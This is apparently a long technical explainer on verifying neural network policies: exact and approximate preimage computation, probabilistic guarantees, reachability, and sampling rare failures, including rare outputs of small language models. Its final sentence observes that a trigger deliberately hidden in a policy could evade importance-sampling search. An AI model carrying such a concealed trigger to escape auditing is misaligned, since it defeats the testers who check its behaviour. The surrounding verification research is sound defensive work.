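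A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on/off settings. In 2020, Matoba and Fleuret computed exact preimages for nine small networks that advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 21 ReLUs in a single hidden layer, which allows about 2.1 million settings, but most never occur. The inputs are the relative altitude, the two aircraft's climb rates and the time until they lose horizontal separation. With one climb rate fixed, three inputs vary. Each ReLU then switches on or off at a plane in three-dimensional space, and 21 planes can cut that space into at most 1,562 pieces, each with one setting.

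Zhang and colleagues ran this exact method on all nine networks for the advice "clear of conflict". On average, the preimage consisted of 131 polytopes and took 6,363 seconds (about 1.8 hours) to compute. The method could not handle the next network they tested, a controller that balances a pole on a cart. That network has two layers of 64 ReLUs, and so up to 2¹²⁸ settings.

### Why no method can be fast in every case

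Even deciding whether any input in a region produces a given output is hard. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an early solver for this problem, and proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof turns a logical formula into a network, so that each way of making the formula true becomes an input that produces the target output. A fast method for networks would therefore also solve a large family of logic problems that have no known fast solution.

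In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) ask how many inputs produce the output. They show that this problem is #P-complete, the counting counterpart of NP-complete. The counting version of an NP-complete problem isn't automatically #P-complete, but here the formula's solutions and the network's inputs match one to one, so counting the inputs also counts the solutions. The result applies to inputs on a grid, since a continuous region contains infinitely many points.

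Describing the whole preimage is at least as hard as computing its size, because the size is the sum of the sizes of the parts described. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) add that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate within any fixed factor of the true size. These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be easy, but they explain why every method below gives up exactness, certainty or scalability.

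*The #DNN-Verification Problem* also describes an exact way to count, which uses any solver for the yes-or-no question:

1. Ask whether any input in the box produces the target output. If none does, the box contributes nothing.
2. Ask whether any input in the box fails to produce it. If none does, the whole box counts.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in half and repeat the procedure on each half.

In a small example with two inputs from 0 to 1, each in steps of 0.01, this method finds that 8,951 of the 10,201 grid points (87.7 per cent) produce the output. The running time rises quickly because each box requires solving up to two NP-complete problems. The braking policy's triangles also have slanted edges, and a box that straddles a slanted edge always contains some inputs that produce the output and some that don't, so without a grid the halving would never end. Polytopes avoid this problem because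 their sides can slant too.

Enumerated regions have uses beyond a verdict. Marzari and colleagues suggest blocking actions in the unsafe ones or adding them to the training data.

### Limits on the score over a region

The simplest way to limit a network's output is to find the range of each part of the calculation separately and add the ranges up. The score of the braking policy, 2v − d + 8 max(0, d − 90), has three parts. For distances from 90 to 94 metres and any speed up to 30, they are at most:

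- 60 for 2v, at a speed of 30;
- −90 for −d, at a distance of 90;
- 32 for the last term, at a distance of 94.

The total is 2, which leaves open whether the policy ever brakes in the strip. Each of the three limits is correct, but the second and third cannot be reached together, because an obstacle cannot be at 90 and 94 metres at once.

A linear bound keeps the distance as a variable in both places. The ReLU is on throughout the strip, so the score is 2v + 7d − 720. The score is greatest at 94 metres and full speed, where it is 60 + 658 − 720 = −2. It is therefore never positive, which proves that the policy never brakes in this strip, whereas sampling inputs could not prove this however many were tested.

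Splitting the strip also makes the separate ranges tight enough to rule out braking. From 90 to 92 metres they give at most 60 − 90 + 16 = −14, and from 92 to 94 at most 60 − 92 + 32 = 0, which still means no braking. Verification routinely involves this choice between tighter bounds on large regions and bounds that take less computation on more small ones.

### Linear relaxation with splitting

The strip was easy because the ReLU stayed on. Over a larger region, a ReLU may be on for some inputs and off for others, which makes it "unstable". Linear relaxation replaces an unstable ReLU with two straight lines, one always above it and one always below. If its input z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

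αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

PREMAP, the framework by Zhang and colleagues that supplied the definition of a preimage in the first section, combines this with repeated splitting. An earlier version, in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, by Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), worked mainly from the inside. The current one does both:

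1. Write the target as inequalities. For a policy that takes the highest-scoring action, there is one for each rival action, saying that the target's score minus the rival's is at least zero.
2. Start with the whole domain as one box, and find the range of every ReLU's input over it.
3. Replace each unstable ReLU with its two lines. Work back from the output to the input, layer by layer, to get a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on each score difference.
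4. For an under-approximation, keep the inputs in the box where every lower bound is at least zero. For an over-approximation, keep those where every upper bound is. Either way, the result is a polytope.
5. Adjust the slopes α by gradient steps to make an under-approximation larger or an over-approximation smaller.
6. Choose the box where the approximation is furthest from the true preimage in volume, and split it. Either halve the range of one input, or divide the box into the part where a chosen ReLU is on and the part where it is off.
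7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 on the new boxes until the volume ratio reaches a target or the permitted number of rounds runs out.

The procedure can be stopped at any time and still give a valid answer. It estimates volumes by random sampling, but uses these estimates only to choose slopes and splits and to decide when to stop. The proof that the polytopes are valid does not depend on the sampling. The volume ratio is still an estimate, because nobody knows the exact volume of the true preimage.

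### What splitting finds in the braking policy

The ReLU's input, d − 90, runs from −90 to 10 over the braking policy's whole domain. The line above the ReLU is then 0.1d, so the score is at most 2v − 0.2d. The over-approximation is therefore the set of inputs with v > d/10, which has an area of 2,500. With α = 0, the line below the ReLU is zero, so the score is at least 2v − d. The under-approximation is therefore the set of inputs with v > d/2, which has an area of 900. The true set has an area of 957.1.

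The table shows the effect of repeatedly halving the distance range, always on the side that contains 90 metres, and then the effect of a single split on the ReLU.

| Splits at (m) | Under-approximation | Volume ratio | Over-approximation | Volume ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 0.94 | 2,500 | 2.61 |
| 50 | 932.1 | 0.97 | 1,500 | 1.57 |
| 50, 75 | 957.1 | 1.00 | 1,081.8 | 1.13 |
| 50, 75, 87.5 | 957.1 | 1.00 | 974.1 | 1.02 |
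| 90 (the ReLU) | 957.1 | 1.00 | 957.1 | 1.00 |

The under-approximation of 900 in the first row is exactly the triangle where braking is correct. A tester who asked for a volume ratio of 0.90 would get this under-approximation at once, with a proof that the policy brakes throughout it, and would see no sign of the faulty triangle. A target of 0.95 forces a split at 50 metres. On the far side of the split, α = 1 gives the larger polytope, which is the faulty triangle.

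Faults are often small, so an under-approximation can have a high volume ratio and still miss them. Choosing a domain where the action is always wrong helps here too. Between 60 and 100 metres, the preimage is only the faulty triangle, so any under-approximation with a ratio above zero proves that a fault exists, and an empty over-approximation would prove that there is none.

### How far PREMAP scales

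On the collision-avoidance networks, PREMAP needed an average of 15 polytopes and 10.8 seconds for an under-approximation with a volume ratio of 0.91. The exact method needed 131 polytopes and 6,363 seconds. A single polytope, computed in about a second, gave an over-approximation with a ratio of 1.04.

Zhang and colleagues then applied their method to three controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Cartpole balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, and they computed the inputs that make it push left. Lunarlander lands a spacecraft, and the target action was firing the main engine. Dubinsrejoin steers an aircraft into formation with another, and the target was one combination of rudder and throttle. The Dubinsrejoin network has two layers of 256 ReLUs each, compared with 64 in the other two networks. For each controller, the researchers widened the range of one input in three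 steps, aiming for volume ratios of 0.75 for the inner approximation and 1.25 for the outer one.

| Controller and range | Polytopes, inside | Time (s) | Polytopes, outside | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, narrowest | 25 | 13.3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Cartpole, widest | 66 | 30.6 | 22 | 11.5 |
| Lunarlander, narrowest | 18 | 14.5 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Lunarlander, widest | 97 | 76.2 | 90 | 72.3 |
| Dubinsrejoin, narrowest | 211 | 182.8 | 20 | 18.7 |
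| Dubinsrejoin, widest | 677 | 589.9 | 43 | 41.5 |

For under-approximations, the computation required grew roughly in proportion to the size of the region. Widening only one input range is a mild test, though, because doubling all eight of Dubinsrejoin's ranges would make the region 256 times as large. The computation required for this network also rises steeply as the target ratio approaches 1.

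An under-approximation can still be useful for checking how a controller behaves in a specific situation. One test covered states in which the lander is left of the pad, moving right and falling fast, so it should fire its main engine. PREMAP took 429 seconds to prove that the controller does so on at least 90 per cent of the inputs in this region. On the rest, the controller may choose the wrong action, or the bounds may have been too loose to prove that it chooses the right one. In a comparison on Cartpole, a leading yes-or-no verifier reported that the controller didn't always choose the required action. PREMAP returned two polytopes on which the controller always does, and they cover about 95 per cent of the preimage.

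The best way to split depends on the number of inputs. For one small Cartpole region, halving input ranges needed 3 polytopes, while splitting on ReLUs needed 106, because one cut through the inputs can settle many ReLUs. With the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, trying a split on every input takes too much computation, so PREMAP splits on ReLUs. Settling one ReLU also restricts the others, and using this information can raise the volume ratio, for example from 0.17 to 0.75 when every pixel could change by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

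These image results cover only variations of one picture. Even then, the ratio reached only 0.43 when a 4 by 4 patch of pixels in the centre could take any values. The Atari agents in earlier sections receive far more pixels, and these results are no evidence that PREMAP could describe all the screens on which such an agent fires.

### Tighter outer limits with INVPROP

PREMAP calculates each ReLU's range from the input box alone. INVPROP, the algorithm in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023), also uses the target output. It considers only inputs that could produce that output, which narrows the ranges. Narrower ranges in one layer allow narrower ranges in the others, so the algorithm goes through the layers repeatedly. In one of the paper's tests, this repetition made the resulting set about ten thousand times smaller.

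INVPROP encloses the preimage with flat boundaries. For each of several directions, it finds a limit that no input in the preimage can pass, then keeps the inputs within all the limits. The resulting set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For the braking policy, the smallest convex set that contains both triangles has an area of 2,500, the same as the unsplit over-approximation in the table. This set includes an obstacle at 75 metres approached at 20 metres per second, where the policy doesn't brake. Tighter bounds can't shrink a single convex set below this size, so INVPROP needs splitting too.

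Kotha and colleagues demonstrate this effect by computing the set of inputs accepted by a small classifier trained to reject unfamiliar ones. A single convex set had a volume ratio of 4.39. Splitting the input space into four parts reduced the ratio to 1.14 in 12 seconds. Computing each boundary exactly, without splitting, took 1,562 seconds and reduced the ratio only to 1.47.

On the 167,000-neuron network mentioned in the paper's abstract, INVPROP helped a verifier prove that small changes to an image don't alter an object detector's output. It did not compute a preimage. The computation needed to refine every layer grows with the square of the network's depth, so INVPROP refined only the last two hidden layers of this network.

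Zhang and colleagues later compared PREMAP with an updated INVPROP that can also compute inner sets. INVPROP gave slightly tighter outer sets on a task with two inputs. On Dubinsrejoin, INVPROP's inner set reached a volume ratio of 0.44 in 361 seconds, while PREMAP's reached 0.77 in 13 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how PREMAP chooses where to split, and suggest combining this with INVPROP's tighter ranges.

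### Accepting a small chance of error

A tester who accepts a small risk of being wrong can get an answer much sooner. Suppose a box contains inputs that may or may not all produce the target action. If less than a share R of the box does so, the chance that n random inputs from it all do is below Rⁿ. Setting this chance equal to δ gives

n = ln δ / ln R.

For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, n is 1,379. If that many random inputs from the box all produce the action, one can be 99.9 per cent confident that at least 99.5 per cent of the box does. The calculation doesn't use the network's weights and is the same for a network of any size.

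ε-ProVe, the method in the enumeration paper by Marzari and colleagues, uses this test inside a halving procedure. It accepts a box if every sample produces the target output, rejects it if none does and otherwise cuts it in two. This tends to produce a great many small boxes. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, look for fewer and larger ones with a method called RF-ProVe. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many shallow decision trees to predict which of them produce the target. Each tree divides the domain into boxes. RF-ProVe takes the boxes that contain only positive examples and tests them with new samples.

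The table shows their comparison, with a target volume ratio of 0.90 for both tasks.

| Method | Shapes, collision avoidance | Time (s) | Shapes, Dubinsrejoin | Volume ratio | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 15 | 12.8 | 1,002 | 0.79 | 656 |
| ε-ProVe | 122 | 0.65 | 4,929 | 0.85 | 260 |
| RF-ProVe | 15 | 0.3 | 136 | 0.90 | 66 |

On Dubinsrejoin, ε-ProVe ran into memory problems and PREMAP fell short of the target. Only RF-ProVe reached it, and about 0.3 per cent of the volume it returned was wrong. Without the second round of sampling, the error was 3.4 per cent, so boxes that look pure in the training sample often aren't.

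The stated confidence applies to each box separately. If each of 136 boxes has a 0.1 per cent chance of falling short of its guarantee, the chance that at least one falls short could be as high as 13.6 per cent. RF-ProVe also skips drawing new samples when a box already contains enough training examples. Those examples helped to determine the box's edges, so they are not an independent test. A tester could fix both problems with moderate extra sampling, by lowering δ and always drawing new samples.

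The permitted error is a greater concern for safety. The strip from 60 to 100 metres has an area of 1,200, and the faulty triangle fills 4.8 per cent of it, so at least one of 1,379 samples would almost certainly land in the triangle. If the triangle were a tenth as large, it would fill 0.48 per cent of the strip, and a box covering the entire strip could qualify as "does not brake" within the permitted error. A share of volume is not a probability, whether a method proves the share or estimates it by sampling.

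### From one decision to many

A preimage contains the inputs that produce an action immediately. A tester may also want the states from which the policy will take the action, or cause a collision, several steps later. These states form a backward reachable set. Computing it requires both the policy and a model of how the environment responds. Together they define a function from the current state to the next, and the preimage of the target states under that function contains the states one step earlier. Each repetition goes back one more step.

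Random disturbances in the environment can affect whether a state reaches the target. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that must reach the target under every possible disturbance from states that may reach it under at least one.

Suppose the braking policy's car drives at 20 metres per second behind a car travelling at between 26 and 30, and its sensor reports any gap beyond 100 metres as 100. In one second, the gap grows by 6 to 10 metres. At this speed, the policy brakes needlessly when the gap is more than 97.1 metres. If the gap is more than 91.1 metres now, the policy must be braking a second later. If the gap is between 87.1 and 91.1 metres, the policy may be braking a second later, depending on the other car's speed. The "may" set therefore begins inside the training range, which ends at 90 metres,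 even though the policy makes no errors within that range.

To prove that the policy avoids a hazard, one needs an over-approximation of the "may" set that contains none of the permitted starting states. To prove that it reaches a goal, one needs an under-approximation of the "must" set that contains all of them. Using the "must" set to check for a hazard would miss every state from which reaching the hazard is possible but not certain.

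Errors accumulate when an over-approximation is computed backward in time, because each step starts from a set that is already too large. Kotha and colleagues show how large these errors can become, using a controller for an object that moves along a line. They computed the states from which the object hits an obstacle up to ten steps later.

| Method | Volume ratio | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| ReBreach-LP, the previous best | 4,021 | 42.9 |
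| INVPROP | 1.46 | 17.9 |

An outer set 4,000 times too large would rule out many safe starting states. INVPROP avoids this by treating the ten steps as one network of 21 layers and tightening the ranges throughout it. Looking back one step for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, it gave a much smaller set than ReBreach-LP in about a third of the time. The set is 257 times smaller according to the paper's text, but the volumes in its table differ by a factor of about 2,570.

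Both of these systems respond linearly to the controller, but most real machines don't, so the environment's response has to be approximated as well as the network. Akinwande and colleagues enclose each nonlinear part of the response in a set of polyhedra, which lets a standard solver handle it together with a ReLU controller. They give one algorithm for outer sets and three for inner sets, of which one is designed for scale, one for precision and one for a balance of the two. Their FABRIC method combines these algorithms with forward analysis, which follows the permitted starting states through time. They report that their backward algorithms significantly outperform earlier ones on a range of standard problems.

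### Certifying a substitute

Another way to handle larger networks is to build them from components that are easier to analyse. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses networks with Bernstein polynomials in place of ReLUs. The coefficients of a Bernstein polynomial directly bound its values over an interval, so good bounds take little calculation. BernBRS computes inner and outer sets in the same run, splitting wherever it estimates that a split will most reduce the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

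Albool and Shoukry tested the method on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, within small boxes around test images. The target was the half of each box where the classifier favoured its label most strongly. On average, the inner set filled 85 per cent of the true set in the best case and 2 per cent in the worst. An older technique, given about the same time, found no inner set in any of the 108 runs. These networks are far larger than the controllers PREMAP handled, but the comparison isn't direct, because PREMAP is designed for ReLUs and Albool and Shoukry did not run it.

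The two larger demonstrations certify a substitute for the system of interest. The first uses a controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables. The runner fell in 8 of 50 test runs. For five of these falls, BernBRS computed which earlier states would lead to the same fall, going back up to 20 steps, or one second. The calculation uses the real controller but approximates the physics as linear along the recorded path. This approximation can be wrong when a foot touches the ground earlier or later than in the recording, and the certificate then guarantees nothing about the simulator, let alone a physical robot.

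The second demonstration replaces part of the network. TinyBERT is a small language model, trained here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Albool and Shoukry trained a Bernstein network, the "student", to imitate its last block and classifier. The student agreed with the original on 99.2 per cent of test sentences. Albool and Shoukry then let one word vary in each of 43 reviews and used BernBRS to find the replacements that provably leave the student's classification unchanged. Of 6,321 candidate words, 6,320 fell in the certified sets. For example, in a review that praises an actor's "brutal" charisma, changing "brutal" to "ruthless" is certified to keep the student's classification positive.

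When they ran TinyBERT on all 6,321 altered sentences, its classification never changed either. This is good evidence about those sentences, but the proof covers only the student. An auditor who replaced a ReLU policy with a student in order to certify it would have the same problem. To extend the guarantee to the original policy, the auditor would have to prove that the two networks' scores never differ by more than some amount η anywhere in the region. Every input there that gives the student a score above η would then provably make the original policy act as well. Agreement on test inputs doesn't establish that limit, because the scores may differ most on untested inputs.

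## Sampling likely inputs and estimating how often the action occurs

To estimate how often a policy will take a target action, or to sample typical inputs that produce it, an auditor needs an input distribution p(x), which gives the probability of each input in a stated setting such as deployment. Knowing which inputs produce the action isn't enough, nor is knowing their certified volume, which counts every input equally.

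### Why the highest-scoring input is seldom typical

Gradient search looks for inputs with high scores, even if those inputs are rare. The braking policy's score is highest, at 60, when the car is touching the obstacle at full speed. If all combinations of speed and distance up to 90 metres are equally likely, the states in which the policy brakes have an average distance of 20 metres, an average speed of 20 metres per second and an average score of 20. Only 2.8 per cent of them score above 50.

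Rewarding likely inputs during the search doesn't fully solve the problem. Rupprecht and colleagues' generator draws a frame from a code of 100 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so the single most likely code is all zeros. Yet nearly all randomly drawn codes lie between 8 and 12 units from that point, because there are vastly more codes at that distance than near the centre. A search that balances score against likelihood is therefore pulled towards the centre, where random codes almost never fall.

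The alternative is to draw inputs at random, in proportion to how probable they are once we know that the policy took the target action. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | target action) ∝ p(x) × p(target action | x).

The second factor, the match term, measures how well the policy's output on x fits the target. For the braking policy, it is 1 if the policy brakes on x and 0 otherwise, so the formula weights each input in the preimage by its probability.

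### Drawing the samples

*BAYES-TREX* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to image classifiers. It samples images that the classifier gives a chosen confidence, such as 100 per cent for one class or 50 per cent for each of two. Sampling for an exact confidence is impossible in practice, because a random search will almost never land on an image that matches it exactly.

They therefore widened the target with a bell curve of width σ:

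match(x) = exp(−(f(x) − target)² / 2σ²).

With their setting of σ = 0.05 and a target confidence of 1, an image with confidence 0.95 has a match of 0.61, falling to 0.14 at confidence 0.90 and 0.0003 at 0.80. A larger σ makes sampling easier, but the samples become more like ordinary inputs, which fit the target poorly. *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (2020), a forerunner of this method, relaxed the target similarly.

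The samples come from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits each input in proportion to its probability:

1. Start from some input x.
2. Propose a new input x′ by changing x slightly at random.
3. Compute the ratio r = p(x′)match(x′) / p(x)match(x). If the proposal rule favours some directions over others, r needs a correction for that.
4. If r is at least 1, move to x′. Otherwise, move with probability r and stay at x the rest of the time.
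5. Record the current input, even if it is the same as before.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times, then discard the early records, which still depend on the starting point.

Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to calculate the total probability of the target action.

Suppose a tester wants states in which the braking policy is undecided, with a score close to 0, and sets σ to 5. The walk is at (44, 20), where the score is −4 and the match is 0.73. A proposed move to (50, 20) lowers the score to −10 and the match to 0.14, so the walk accepts it 19 per cent of the time, whereas it always accepts the reverse move.

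If the target is "brake", a walk with small steps has trouble reaching the faulty triangle because it would have to cross the gap between the two triangles, where the policy doesn't brake. Even at full speed, that gap is 34 metres wide. Several walks started in different places can reach both triangles, but the number that end in each depends on where they started, so it doesn't show how probable each triangle is.

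### What sampling found in image classifiers

Booth and colleagues first tested a classifier for CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes containing cubes, cylinders and spheres. They defined the distribution of scenes themselves and left out one kind of object, so any confident prediction of that object would be a mistake. One sampled scene contained only cylinders and cubes, but the classifier was 97.1 per cent confident that it contained one sphere. A map of the pixels important to the prediction highlighted a small red cylinder. When they removed the cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1 per cent.

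For handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, Booth and colleagues had no formula for the input distribution, so they trained generators and sampled the generators' latent codes. They compared the results with examples from the ordinary test sets. The classifier was about equally confident in two classes for only 12 of 10,000 test digits, which covered 10 pairs of digits. Sampling produced such images for 38 of the 45 possible pairs. The test set also contained 84 apparent high-confidence errors, but inspection showed that 60 of these were correct predictions on mislabelled images.

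Sometimes the sampler found nothing. With a sharper type of generator, it rarely found images of digits that left the classifier undecided. Either the generator was hard to sample, or the classifier was seldom undecided about sharp images. To check, the researchers trained a second classifier to be undecided about every digit. Sampling then worked for all ten pairs they tried, so they concluded that the first classifier was seldom undecided. This control is useful but easy to pass, because images that leave the second classifier undecided are everywhere. It doesn't prove that the sampler would find them if they were rare.

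Random samples also allow comparisons that optimisation results wouldn't support. Booth and colleagues compared a digit classifier with a version adapted to a new set of images. The adapted version was more accurate overall, at 71 per cent against 61. But when they labelled 100 images on which each was highly confident, the adapted version was less accurate, at 72 per cent against 80. This fits their suspicion that the adaptation made it overconfident, although a difference of eight images in 100 could easily be chance.

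The method works only with fairly short latent codes. Each step of a walk took one to four seconds, and nobody has a general rule for how long a walk should run. The images sampled for "two blue spheres" had an average confidence of 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so some missed the target badly.

### Sampling tasks for robot controllers

*RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach from single images to whole runs of a robot. It samples tasks, such as an arrangement of obstacles or a position to reach, from a stated distribution. A simulator runs the controller on each task, and a behaviour function turns the run into a number, such as its length, its jerkiness or its closest approach to an obstacle.

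They argue that likely situations deserve at least as much attention as extreme ones. If a car will drive only in New York City, its developers would learn more from a mild swerve when a pedestrian steps towards it at city speed than from a wild swerve when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour.

RoCUS has two modes. Matching mode looks for runs whose behaviour is close to a chosen value, such as a commute of one hour. Maximal mode looks for high values of a behaviour that has no natural upper limit. It calculates b₀, the number of standard deviations a run lies above the average, and converts this to 1/(1 + e^(−b₀)), with a target of 1. An average run scores 0.50, a run one standard deviation above average scores 0.73, two 0.88 and three 0.95. These shrinking gains keep the most extreme runs from dominating the sample.

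Choosing σ directly is awkward because its value depends on the units, so Zhou and colleagues have the user choose a unit-independent share α instead. In matching mode, the program sets σ so that a share α of ordinary tasks produces behaviour within √3 σ of the target, which is how far a flat distribution with standard deviation σ extends on each side of its centre. Setting α to 0.1 is roughly like keeping the tenth of all tasks whose behaviour is closest to the target, except that better matches count for more.

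A simpler approach is to run many random tasks and keep the few most extreme. Zhou and colleagues found that as the number of tasks grows, the selected runs become nearly alike. Keeping a fixed share of the runs instead of a fixed number avoids this. With α at 0.1, 10,000 random tasks yield 1,000 independent examples without a random walk. The walk becomes worthwhile when α is much smaller.

In the first demonstration, a simulated robot had to cross an arena from the lower left corner to the upper right. One controller was a neural network that had learned from example paths to choose a heading based on its position and 16 distance readings. The researchers sampled obstacle layouts on which this network stayed close to the straight line between the corners. The network mostly passed to the left, even when they restarted the sampler repeatedly. Nothing in its structure favours either side,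 so they attribute the preference to the training data or randomness in training.

The sampled layouts also had obstacles very close to the robot's path. The network had learned to pass this close to obstacles from example paths that a smoothing step had pulled tight around them, which is risky for a real robot that can't steer perfectly. Sampling reduced the network's average deviation only from 0.378 to 0.301, so the sampled runs were only modestly straighter than its usual ones. For a conventional path planner, the deviation fell from 0.470 to 0.162.

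In the second demonstration, a robot arm with seven joints had to reach under a T-shaped divider on a table. One controller steered the hand with a formula that bends a straight path around obstacles, and it succeeded in fewer than 15 per cent of attempts. Failures were so common that a sample of them would have looked like a sample of all the tasks, so Zhou and colleagues instead sampled the targets that the hand came closest to reaching. These targets were all on the left. The formula kept the hand clear of the divider but ignored the rest of the arm, and on the right the forearm or elbow tended to catch on the edge.

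Widening the clearance around the divider from 10 centimetres or less to 20 kept the whole arm further away. RoCUS reports a drastic improvement, and a new round of sampling found successful targets on both sides. This controller wasn't a neural network, but the procedure would be the same for one, since RoCUS needs only to run the controller.

Later methods train a diffusion model to generate failures directly. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports a closer match to the true distribution of failures than earlier methods, on problems with up to 1,200 dimensions. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the model missed a few very rare failures in which a vehicle steered abnormally after a collision, which is a serious drawback for anyone looking for unusual situations.

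### How often the braking fault occurs

The faulty triangle makes up 6.0 per cent of the area of the braking policy's preimage. To turn this into a frequency, we can assume that one state in 1,000 in deployment has an obstacle beyond 90 metres, and that states are spread evenly within each side of the 90-metre line.

- Below 90 metres, the policy brakes on 900 of 2,700 units of area, or a third. These states make up 0.999 of the total, so correct braking has a probability of 0.333.
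- Beyond 90 metres, it brakes on 57.1 of 300 units, or 19.0 per cent. These states make up 0.001 of the total, so needless braking has a probability of 0.00019, or one state in 5,250.

Needless braking therefore makes up about 0.06 per cent of all braking decisions, a hundredth of its share by area. At one decision per second, the policy would still brake needlessly about once every hour and a half on average.

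The table repeats the calculation for other settings.

| Setting | States beyond 90 m | Needless braking | Share of braking decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | none | never | 0% |
| Deployment, as above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 state in 5,250 | 0.06% |
| Every input equally likely | 1 in 10 | 1 state in 53 | 6.0% |
| Open roads | 1 in 5 | 1 state in 26 | 12.5% |

The policy is the same in every row, so a reported frequency is only as reliable as the input distribution used to estimate it. Moving from city streets to open roads could raise the frequency two-hundredfold.

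The low frequency also limits what random samples reveal. In the deployment setting, only one braking state in 1,750 lies in the faulty triangle, so a tester who draws 1,000 independent braking states has a 56 per cent chance of missing the fault. Such samples accurately show what the policy normally does, but searching for unusual causes requires a different distribution or a target such as needless braking.

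### Estimating a small probability

The obvious way to estimate an event's probability is to run the policy on random inputs and count how often the event occurs. If the event has probability p and the tester draws N inputs, the typical relative error is about 1/√(Np). Reducing the error to 10 per cent therefore takes about 100/p runs, which is 525,000 for the braking fault. For a probability of one in 100,000 it takes about 10 million, as *SCARCE* (2026) also calculates.

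Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing inputs from a different distribution q, called the proposal, in which the event is more common. It then corrects for the change by weighting each input:

P(event) = average, over x drawn from q, of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if the event occurs at x, otherwise 0).

Suppose the tester takes half of the samples from beyond 90 metres, which is 500 times their normal share. Each of these samples gets a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. Needless braking occurs in 9.5 per cent of all samples, so its estimated frequency is 0.095 × 0.002 = 0.00019, which is correct. Reducing the error to 10 per cent now takes about 950 samples.

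The method goes wrong if q never or rarely samples part of the event. If the tester's distant samples all lie between 90 and 95 metres, some will still show needless braking, but these come from only a sixty-fourth of the faulty triangle, so the estimate will be 64 times too low. The tester can't detect this from the samples, because none come from the missing part. If q includes the rest but rarely samples it, the estimate is usually too low, but it is occasionally far too high because one of the rarely sampled inputs is drawn and given a very large weight.

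For a controller that acts over many steps, the best sampling distribution depends on the state at each step. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) trains a proposal distribution that changes with the state. In a balancing task, it learned to push a pendulum further in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning.

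### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe a general version of the problem, which they call low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some yes-or-no property, over a formally specified input distribution, when the property is too rare to estimate by counting sampled cases. They studied language models that always choose the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word), which is the same form of decision as a policy choosing its highest-scoring action.

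Their three models were transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. For each distribution, they chose up to 256 target tokens that the model produces with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true probabilities by running 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each estimation method was then allowed only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so simply counting how often a target token appeared would almost always have returned zero.

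"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two importance sampling methods. The simpler one, ITGIS, uses the gradient to sample tokens that are likely to raise the target's score more often, treating each position independently. The other, MHIS, runs the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm on whole strings, with a proposal distribution proportional to p(x) exp(score/T). This is again the product of the input distribution and a match term, and the temperature T controls how strongly the target's score counts.

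The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary inputs, record its internal numbers (the activations) or its scores, and estimate how often these would reach values that produce the target, without searching for inputs that do so. The simpler method, GLD, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. QLD splits each input's last-layer activations into the part along one important direction and the remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder, so 65,536 inputs give 4.3 billion combinations. If both parts contribute equally to producing the target, this can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a probability of one in 100 million from about 100 million to about 10,000.

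Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The table gives averages over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

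Importance sampling did best on every model. MHIS did best on the largest, probably because each token's effect there depends more on the other tokens. The estimates were still rough. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high.

### When no triggering input can be found

In an importance sampling estimate, only the sampled inputs on which the event occurred contribute to the average. If the search finds no such input, the estimate is zero. This doesn't show that the event is impossible, since it may be rare, or fairly common among inputs that the search never tried.

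Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of SHA-256, a function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so if a model computed this function, importance sampling would estimate the probability of any chosen output as zero. Treating the bits as random gives an estimate of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ without any search. A trigger deliberately hidden in a policy could defeat the search in the same way.

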